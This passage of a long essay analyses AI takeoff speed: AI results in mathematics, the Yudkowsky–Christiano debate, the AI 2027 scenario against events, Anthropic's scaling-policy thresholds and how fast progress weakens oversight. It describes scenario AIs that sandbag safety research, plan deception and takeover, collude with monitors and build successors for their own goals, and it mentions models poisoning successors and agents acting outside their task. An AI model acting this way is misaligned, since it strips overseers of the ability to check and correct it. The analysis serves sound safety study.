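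Six weeks later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the whole Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Also on 20 November, Alpöge and a colleague announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

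Binder ranked open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of papers. Mathematicians and AI resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
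| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

AI solved the most famous problems at least as quickly as the rest, so its successes were not limited to questions that nobody had tried hard to answer. Explicit counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs that something always holds, made up only a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

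The costs were also low. For nine problems with usable data, Binder estimates that finding a solution cost an average of $110 in computation, although Navier–Stokes cost about $2.7 million. By comparison, a mathematician needs roughly four and a half months of full-time work for an ordinary paper. These estimates are very uncertain, but AI would still be far cheaper even if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

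### Why the results came so suddenly

In August 2026 METR looked for changes in the pace of discovery in several fields. It found that the discovery of software security flaws had sped up sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, disclosed six flaws in 2025 and 39 in the first seven months of 2026. In mathematics, METR found that progress had "accelerated somewhat". AI had helped to solve a total of three problems across five well-known lists, which METR called weak evidence.

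The Erdős problems show why acceleration was hard to measure. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on the main list between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier. METR saw a rise in solutions in 2024 that it could not explain, before AI was solving many of the problems.

METR's note came before the autumn's results. Fourteen weeks later, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But a sudden burst of results doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Suppose people have already solved the easier famous problems, leaving 90 with difficulties spread evenly between 100 and 130. An AI whose ability starts at 50 and rises by a steady ten points a month would solve none for five months, then 30 a month for the next three.

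Ability may not actually have risen so evenly, but the olympiad medals, the expert-level problems and the unit distance result were successive steps, and even the Riemann proof followed a large partial result. That partial result surprised experts too. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on jumps

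Yudkowsky has long expected AI as a whole to jump in ability around human level. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects a steep but continuous rise, and explained why in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky objected to the essay almost passage by passage in a written chat with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but much less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Natural selection can't have added many genes between the two. It shaped human brains for tasks such as making hand axes and outwitting other people, yet the same brains can also build nuclear power plants. A small change in design can therefore bring a huge range of new abilities, and AI researchers might come across a similar change.

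Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. General problem-solving was a by-product, and a process that steadily improves one thing can change its by-products suddenly. AI companies work directly on making AI useful, so he argues that its usefulness should rise more smoothly. He also argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one, which will already have changed the world a great deal.

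This argument is a good reason not to base a forecast on chimpanzees, but Yudkowsky objects that it gives no positive reason to expect a smooth curve. He accepts that an advance will always have a precursor, but the precursor may have almost none of the advance's effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was nearly so but produced no useful power. AlphaGo contained only a small amount of new technology, yet it broke the trend in Go performance.

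Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Yudkowsky expects this prediction to be wrong. He thinks regulation and slow institutions would keep weaker AI from having much effect on the economy, which would stay close to its usual trend until a much more powerful AI suddenly ended it.

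Christiano called his scenario a slow takeoff, but it could still be very quick. If the growth rate itself rises exponentially, AI passes the test as long as that rate takes more than about 13 months to double. Starting from 3%, the economy could then complete its first one-year doubling in a little over five years. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* compares both views with that of the economist Robin Hanson:

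| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump around human level without self-improvement | Yes | No | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Economic growth | No significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with some doublings taking about a year | A new steady rate, doubling in weeks to months |

Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore agree about the feedback loop but disagree about how much would first be done by weaker AI. The same source describes a jump with "missing gears", where a system barely works until the last part is in place. A computer copy of a human brain is a likely example, because doing 99% of the work of making one would probably not produce 99% of a brain's abilities.

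### Which view the three fields support

Chess fits Christiano's view best. Go is the strongest case for Yudkowsky's view, though part of AlphaGo's jump probably came from DeepMind spending far more on Go than anyone had before. Such a jump is less likely in AI research, where companies already spend enormous sums. Even AlphaGo improved in visible stages between its matches against Fan, Lee and Ke.

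In mathematics, AI's ability seems to have risen steeply but in stages, as Christiano would expect, while the number of results it produced jumped, as Yudkowsky might expect. Both matter for a takeoff, because people feel the effects of what AI does and may not notice its ability rising beforehand. In all three fields, weaker systems came first, which favours Christiano on the main point.

Chess, Go and mathematics offer little evidence on whether those weaker systems change the world. A chess champion has no effect on economic output. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for any of OpenAI's October results, although he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. So AI became superhuman at a valued intellectual skill with almost no immediate economic effect, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. Programming is evidence against that picture,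 since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code while people still directed the research. Christiano's test is unresolved because the world economy has not yet had either kind of doubling.

The range between experts and the best humans seems narrow for modern methods. AI went from expert level to clearly past everyone in about 22 years in chess, under two years in Go and about a year in mathematics. But these are only three cases, and the mathematics result involved feedback. Without the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, the last step in mathematics might have taken closer to two years.

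### Why checkable answers make a difference

A computer can tell who has won a game of Go or whether a Lean proof is valid, so AI can be trained on an enormous number of attempts. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. In medicine or management, it may take months to learn whether a decision was right.

Being able to check proofs also makes a low success rate acceptable. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. About 63% of those results were full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems attempted. Where proofs came with Lean certificates, a computer could check them without an expert reading each one. A company that received 4,000 business plans, 6% of them excellent, would have no such automatic way to find the good ones. At first, OpenAI had certificates for only 42% of the problems. Of the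 proofs without certificates, it withdrew three and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for difficult mathematics.

People had also chosen the problems and stated them precisely, often decades earlier. Solving them shows little about whether AI can tell which new questions are worth asking or explain its answers. Aaronson wrote that hardly anyone had yet understood any of OpenAI's proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, could not read one on a problem from her own field without AI's help. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof and gave up after more than 250,000 pages.

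A superintelligence would also need broad capabilities, and AI might take much longer to cross the human range in fields such as management or diplomacy, which have no equivalent of Lean.

Being able to check answers does not guarantee rapid progress. METR examined seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, all with clear numerical scores, and found no clear acceleration up to August 2026. One was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which resembles real AI research. Competitors had cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019, but the five improvements credited to AI made up a fairly small share of this. METR suggests that people may have spent less on AI for these problems than for finding security flaws, or that the problems may be harder for language models. AI companies may also keep their best algorithms secret, which would fit the acceleration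 METR later measured inside Anthropic.

### How much notice mathematicians had

AI's first major research result in mathematics came about six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who judged progress by the number of famous problems solved would have had even less warning, because that number stayed low until the autumn. The gold medal came 16 months before the proof, and the expert-level problems about a year before it.

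Gradually harder tests can therefore give earlier warning than waiting for AI to do something no person has done. In fields without checkable answers, these tests would need expert judges, who take time and often disagree. Outside testers would also need access to unreleased models, since OpenAI used one for its October results.

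## The AI 2027 scenario compared with events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), published by the AI Futures Project on 3 April 2025, is the best-known attempt to describe a whole takeoff month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by December. In one ending, people stay in control, and in the other, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend neither, and in July 2026 they published their own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

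### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

The story combines copying, faster thinking and successor-building. Each of OpenBrain's models does part of the research that leads to the next one.

| Model | Date in the story | Copies and speed | Speed of algorithmic progress compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Not given | 1.5 times, later 2 times |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Thousands | 3 times |
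| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000, equal to 50,000 top coders at 30 times human speed | 4 times, rising to 10 by June |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 at 50 times human speed | 50 times |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | 400,000 at roughly 100 times human speed | Not given |

AI 2027 calls the last column the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in three weeks without it, including the time experiments take. AI 2027 assumes that algorithms account for half of normal progress and computing power for the other half. Computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

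Agent-1 produces and filters training data for Agent-2, and OpenBrain then updates Agent-2's parameters every day instead of waiting months for a new training run. Copies of Agent-2 help find two methods that make Agent-3 possible. The first lets a model reason in long lists of numbers, which carry far more information than words but are unreadable to people. In the second, OpenBrain uses a lot of computation on each problem, keeps the best answers, trains the model to reach them directly, and then repeats the process, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. Agent-3 then discovers more efficient ways of learning, which lead to Agent-4. A single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human.

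Agent-4's copies could do the work of 15 million people, which fits the later estimate by Chan and colleagues that one company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. AI 2027 assumes that this labour makes algorithms improve only 50 times as fast, because the copies have to wait for experiments.

### Where the multipliers came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, start with a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that does the coding work of a company's best engineer 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. They guess that coding would then go about 100 times as fast, and estimate how much this would help the rest of the research:

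- The company could give all its chips to its most important project for a while (1.5 to 3 times as fast).
- Researchers could find ways to run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- They would waste less computation on bugs and failed runs (1.2 to 2 times).
- Each experiment could test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).
- The copies would share blind spots, which would slow research slightly (0.8 to 1 times).

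Multiplying these together gives about 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5. The story uses 4.

The next milestone is a superhuman researcher, which can also choose and interpret experiments. The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for this, which they rejected because it "feels too high". They relied on small surveys instead. Staff who think 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth as many chips for each hour of thought. Using a poll of six AI safety researchers, adjusted by their own judgement, they estimated that this would cut progress per hour of thought to 22%, so research would go about seven times as fast. Having 30 times as many workers would add a factor of 3. Making every worker as good as the best would add 2.5, based on answers from eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Shared blind spots would roughly halve the total:

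7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26

A second calculation, based on guesses by five current or former AI company employees, gave 24, so they settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations include the same figure of 2.5 and the rejected method gave a result 16 times as high. Forethought, which seems to have used the same five people's answers, chose a median of eight. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that every copy is as good as the company's best researcher.

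To get dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step would take people working without AI, and then sped it up by the multiplier:

| Step | Time with people only | Multiplier during the step | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | About 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
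| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

The two highest multipliers are based on extending the gap between typical and top researchers well beyond the human range. For the last step, the 80% range for how long people would take without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Assuming a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the forecast's median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the story, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

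### The predictions for 2025 and 2026

| In the story | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5%, and 81% by the end of the year |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| The leading company has yearly revenue of $18 billion | Late 2025 | OpenAI had about $20 billion |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |
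| Agent-1's training takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations | By early 2026 | Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ |
| AI coding speeds up AI research | Early 2026 | Yes; Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May |
| China merges its companies' AI research | Mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |
| Chinese models are 6 months behind | Mid-2026 | About 7 months |
| The leader can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Mid-2026 | Probably not |
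| AI does three-week coding tasks with 80% reliability | End of 2026 | 27-hour tasks with 50% reliability in November |

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, found that nearly all the events the scenario predicted would happen by August had happened by the end of September. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, its co-authors Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each number with the scenario and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%, a pace at which AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027 instead of March. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The scenario's largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

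The most revealing error in AI 2027 may be its forecast of training compute. Anthropic's models became very good at AI research with less than a fortieth of the computation that Agent-1 needed in the scenario. This suggests that better algorithms mattered more, and bigger training runs less, than AI 2027 predicted.

In August, AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind the AI 2027 scenario. That changed in November with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put events five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz likewise called the measured acceleration "several months ahead" of AI 2027. Either AI's contribution rose very quickly in the autumn or Lifland and colleagues had been underestimating it.

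The size of the lead is uncertain. If algorithms account for half of normal progress, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up means algorithms are improving 2.4 times as fast as normal. The scenario reaches that level around January 2027, so this simpler calculation puts events about two months ahead. METR also said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3-fold. AI's contribution would then be about where the scenario had it in early 2026, and events would be well behind the scenario.

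Time horizons also appear to be behind the scenario's schedule. Going from 27 hours to three working weeks would take about two more doublings, or seven to eight months at the current pace, and the scenario requires 80% reliability as well. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason to doubt that events in general are ahead of the scenario.

### How the authors changed their minds

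Not everyone who wrote AI 2027 expected its dates to be right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. When they published it, they still considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, median somewhat later | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
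| Around the end of 2025 | Full coding automation in late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman researcher in 2027 | Superhuman researcher in 2027 |

Forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, though their milestones differ slightly. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its original model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. One important reason was that the new model assumed smaller speed-ups from AI that could do only part of the research.

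METR's result is evidence against that assumption. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports a similar shift by Paul Christiano, who had argued for a more gradual takeoff and now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months.

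Such large swings in 18 months are a good reason not to rely heavily on any one of these forecasts, though the forecasters have published and explained each change.

### Criticisms of the timeline model

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* extrapolated the growth of time horizons to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. It gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Critics objected that such a trend reaches infinity by a fixed date almost regardless of where it starts. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, whether today's AI can do tasks that take a minute or a month. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, which a few years of data can't establish.

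Lifland responded in May 2025 with corrections and an analysis of how much the superexponential assumption mattered. A further revision in July moved the median forecast a year and a half later. The AI 2027 team also found that they had drawn one of the scenario's charts incorrectly. Time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace shown by the original curve, but at 104% of the pace shown by a curve that the model actually produced.

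By August 2026 the authors agreed that the method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to automate coding. They added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The speedup method assumes that the gain above normal speed grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If AI already made programmers four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, full automation would take only 13 months.

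All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. They say they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing, though they accept that their existing views may have unconsciously biased them.

Other forecasters reached later dates. FutureSearch, which worked on the original timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the AI Futures forecasters did. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used a model with fewer parts and assumed no superexponential growth. It came out nine months before METR's findings at Anthropic, which make 2032 look late. The model treats coding and choosing experiments as one skill, so it can't predict how fast a takeoff would go once AI became much better than people at choosing them.

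Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that matches top experts at everything as one more problem in AI research. People who expect slow progress usually think this step depends on outside factors, such as collecting data in other fields. METR studied only AI research, so its report provides no evidence on whether they are right. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused some of the acceleration at Anthropic.

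His first point seems right. The scenario goes from a superhuman researcher in August 2027 to superintelligence in December, and there is less evidence for those four months than for anything before them. The AI 2027 team has accepted one related criticism and in August added training time to its model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### What a scenario can show

AI 2027 shows that the steps of a fast takeoff can fit together. In the scenario, OpenBrain has enough chips to run its copies, the copies have enough to do, and each model can plausibly help to build the next. A detailed story also makes hidden assumptions easier to find. For example, AI 2027 says that if AI systems still reason in readable English when they take over research, people would notice bad goals much more easily and the story would be more hopeful.

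AI 2027 can't show that the steps it describes are likely. As Lifland says, each added detail makes a story less probable. Ten independent steps that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all happening. But a takeoff doesn't need every detail of the scenario. For instance, progress has accelerated even though China has not merged its AI companies' research, as it does in the scenario. A fast takeoff of some kind is therefore more likely than this particular one.

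The scenario's good record so far is also weak evidence that its later chapters are accurate. AI 2027 bases its account of 2025 and 2026 mostly on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, it has to guess how AI would change those trends, and it warns that progress from an automated research engineer to an AI better than everyone at everything could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

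### When people lose control in the story

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff lose the ability to check the AI's work months before they lose the power to switch it off. In April 2027, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in a day. By June, most of the company's researchers can no longer contribute anything useful, and by September they can barely follow the work.

That month, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. When the team adds random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been deliberately underperforming. Tools that monitor its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Managers reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

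An employee leaks the team's memo in October, and a joint committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress during every week of debate. In the ending where people lose control, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own goals, and by November the older models that are supposed to monitor Agent-5 are either too weak to understand it or on its side. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning.

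In December, people could probably still shut Agent-5 down, but they have come to depend on its advice and see no reason to. The AI Futures Project describes this as probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

Other decisions in the story are just as rushed. Outside testers get Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3, a week before its public release. In February, the President puts off major action on OpenBrain and Chinese spies steal Agent-2.

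OpenBrain's managers have nine months between the first superhuman coder and the end of human control. The public has only about two months, because it first hears of Agent-4 in October. If events are really five months ahead of the scenario and stay that far ahead, the committee's vote would come in May 2027 and the last chance to switch the AI off would come in July.

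## How much warning people would get

The public could get as little warning of a real takeoff as it does in AI 2027, because the earliest evidence would be inside a company. Anthropic has a written threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and its models may have crossed it by July 2026, but outsiders didn't learn of this until November.

### What counts as crossing the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's models cross the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. They also cross it if they cause a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has these conditions:

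- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
- The rate is double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.
- Automated research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

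Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one year. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough to reach that rate, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its pace.

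Crossing the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stopping. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems. It also plans to test its models' behaviour more systematically and have at least one outside expert review its risk reports. It recommends that every developer at this level make a strong case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and that neither hostile states that steal the models nor insiders, including the chief executive, could use them to cause one. But Anthropic says it can't promise to meet these standards if its competitors don't.

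### From July to November

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August, covering the models it had by 15 July. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models. Anthropic also said in the report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research.

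Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 11 days' worth of progress at the old pace, and no existing measurement is nearly that precise. Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

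The August report also revealed an internal system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead of Mythos 5, the strongest model the company had released, on Anthropic's general index of ability. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He guesses that Anthropic had not given Model 2 many general skills because it was meant for internal work. If so, a threshold based on general ability could miss some of the progress that matters most for a takeoff.

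On 5 November, METR published its review of the section on automated research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold by 15 July. In the same week, Cotra reports, Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 15 July |
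|---|---|---|
| 15 July | The period covered by the risk report ends | 0 |
| 14 August | Anthropic reports that the pace has not yet doubled | 30 |
| 20 October | METR reviews a different section, on misaligned AI | 97 |
| Early November | Anthropic's filing says it may imminently meet the threshold | About 110 |
| 5 November | METR says the July models had plausibly crossed it | 113 |

METR calls it plausible that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, which seems right. Cotra goes further and thinks it has. Her case is strong on the cause of the acceleration, because the policy requires only that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Her case is weaker on the pace. The policy requires a comparison with Anthropic's fastest sustained progress, but METR compared recent progress with a period that may have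 been unusually slow for the company. However, the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, so the company could cross the threshold before any measurement showed a doubling.

Anthropic's rules allow longer delays than this one. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, and each report can leave out up to the last 30 days before publication. An event at the start of that gap could therefore go unreported for seven months, and an outside review might take another month. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days, but this helps only if the company notices the increased risk.

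Anthropic doesn't always notice problems quickly. The August report disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on some contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025 to April 2026. If AI progress doubled in speed, a flaw that took eleven months to find would go unnoticed through nearly two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

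Outside reviewers can also catch mistakes in what a company looks for. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected that the argument ignored the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. Anthropic updated the threshold between the two reports. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording is acceptable, but he expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

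### What a delay costs at different speeds

During the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic, there was as much progress as in about five months at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, which Chan and colleagues' accelerating example reaches after about 17 months, there would have been about two years' worth in those eleven weeks.

| Delay | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
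|---|---|---|
| 30 days from the end of the period covered to the risk report | 2 months | 10 months |
| 11 weeks of access for METR | 5 months | 2 years |
| 16 weeks from 15 July to METR's review | 7 months | 3 years |
| 6 months between risk reports | 1 year | 5 years |
| 2 years to pass a law | 4 years | 20 years |

If AI progress were ten times faster, METR would have had to finish in about eight days, and a legislature would have had to pass its law in ten weeks, to fall no further behind than at the old pace.

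The last row also assumes a constant pace for two years. If the pace started at double and doubled again after a year, AI would make six years' worth of progress before the law passed. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace would reach ten times the original seven months before the law passed.

The threshold itself could come too late. In the same example, the pace takes about seven and a half months to go from double to tenfold, and a 16-week delay would use up half of that. A threshold of 1.5 times the old pace would give about three months' more warning. It would also cause more false alarms, since estimates of Anthropic's recent progress ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. Anthropic accepts that it might be sensible to have earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding measures.

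### How speed weakens control

As AI takes over more research, fewer people understand how the newest models work. Chan and colleagues warn that people would lose the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to fix them. A manager who stops reading code because Claude writes it well may be unable to judge it a year later. Other AI systems could check the work, but nobody yet knows how to make them reliable enough. Chan and colleagues also say that recent models have become harder to oversee.

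Suppose a company's safety team needs four months to study each new model thoroughly. If a model arrives every six months, the team finishes with two months to spare. If one arrives every three months, the team falls a month further behind with each model, and it finishes studying the sixth as the ninth arrives. By then, any flaw in the sixth could have passed to three successors. The company could hire more safety teams, but they would need experienced people and chips that it also wants for research.

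A flaw could pass from one model to the next through training data that the older model writes, or through a mistake in the code that trains the newer one. Chan and colleagues also consider deliberate sabotage, in which a model with its own goals "poisons" the next one. Anthropic's policy describes the risk that AI systems could manipulate the evidence people use to decide whether a successor is safe. Containment is not reliable either. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents at OpenAI acted outside the task the company had given them.

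Some defences also take longer than the threats they counter. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Computer security is more balanced because both attack and defence can run at the speed of AI. The order in which abilities appear matters too. Chan and colleagues point out that a model capable of serious biological work might arrive before good enough safeguards against misuse do.

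Speed can also widen the leader's advantage. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rival and doubles its pace while the rival's stays the same. After a year, the company's lead equals 15 months of progress at the old pace. If it went ten times as fast, its lead would be more than nine years. This assumes the rival can't copy or steal the leader's methods, but Chan and colleagues expect the spread of abilities to limit the advantage somewhat.

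A large lead could weaken the checks that normally stop one government or company from dominating others. Chan and colleagues give the example of a state that turns a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Its rivals might anticipate this and threaten to attack while they still could, so even the expectation of a takeoff might be dangerous.

### Reasons to expect more time

AI that speeds up research on new models can also speed up research on controlling them. Claude agents have already outperformed two human researchers on a problem in supervising stronger models. If safety research also went twice as fast, the team in the example would need two months for each model, so it could keep up with a new model every three months.

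But the agents did well on a problem with a clear score. No comparable score shows whether a model has hidden goals, and people who rely on AI to look for them have to trust that AI. Anthropic's policy calls for very high standards of evidence at this stage, on the grounds that models may do much of the risk analysis and could be good at deception. AI will probably help a great deal with finding known kinds of flaws, but it is much less certain to shorten the work of deciding whether to trust a new kind of model.

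Governments could also use AI, and Chan and colleagues suggest preparing safe ways to use it in policy work. It would be most useful for analysing evidence and drafting rules, and less useful for negotiating or winning votes. Suppose a quarter of the two years needed to pass a law is spent on analysis and drafting, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The law would then take about 19 months. If AI were advancing at ten times the old pace, it would still make more than 15 years' worth of progress in that time.

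The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more fundamental objection, that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects depend on how quickly institutions adopt it and how quickly physical work gets done. A better model does not immediately give a hospital new procedures or a factory new machines. Chan and colleagues accept part of this. They write that even an AI that surpassed people at everything might not greatly accelerate technology as a whole, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and compliance with regulations all take time.

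Mathematics supports this view, since AI solved some of the field's most famous problems in 2026 with almost no immediate effect on the economy. The argument is also a good reason to doubt that a new economy would emerge within months of the first superintelligence. If an AI needed physical infrastructure such as factories to become dangerous, people would have more time to respond, because they could still switch it off during construction.

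The objection is much weaker inside AI companies. They can start using a new model for research as soon as it works, without persuading customers or getting a regulator's approval. At Anthropic, the share of research that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from almost nothing to a quarter in five months. Slow adoption elsewhere could even leave people with less warning. Hospitals, shops and offices would look much the same while the research changed completely, so anyone who judged AI by its effect on economic growth might not notice a takeoff until it was over.

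### What current laws require

Governments could require companies to report such changes, but Chan and colleagues say current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify what to measure. The rules they cite include a California law and a New York law, both from 2025, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

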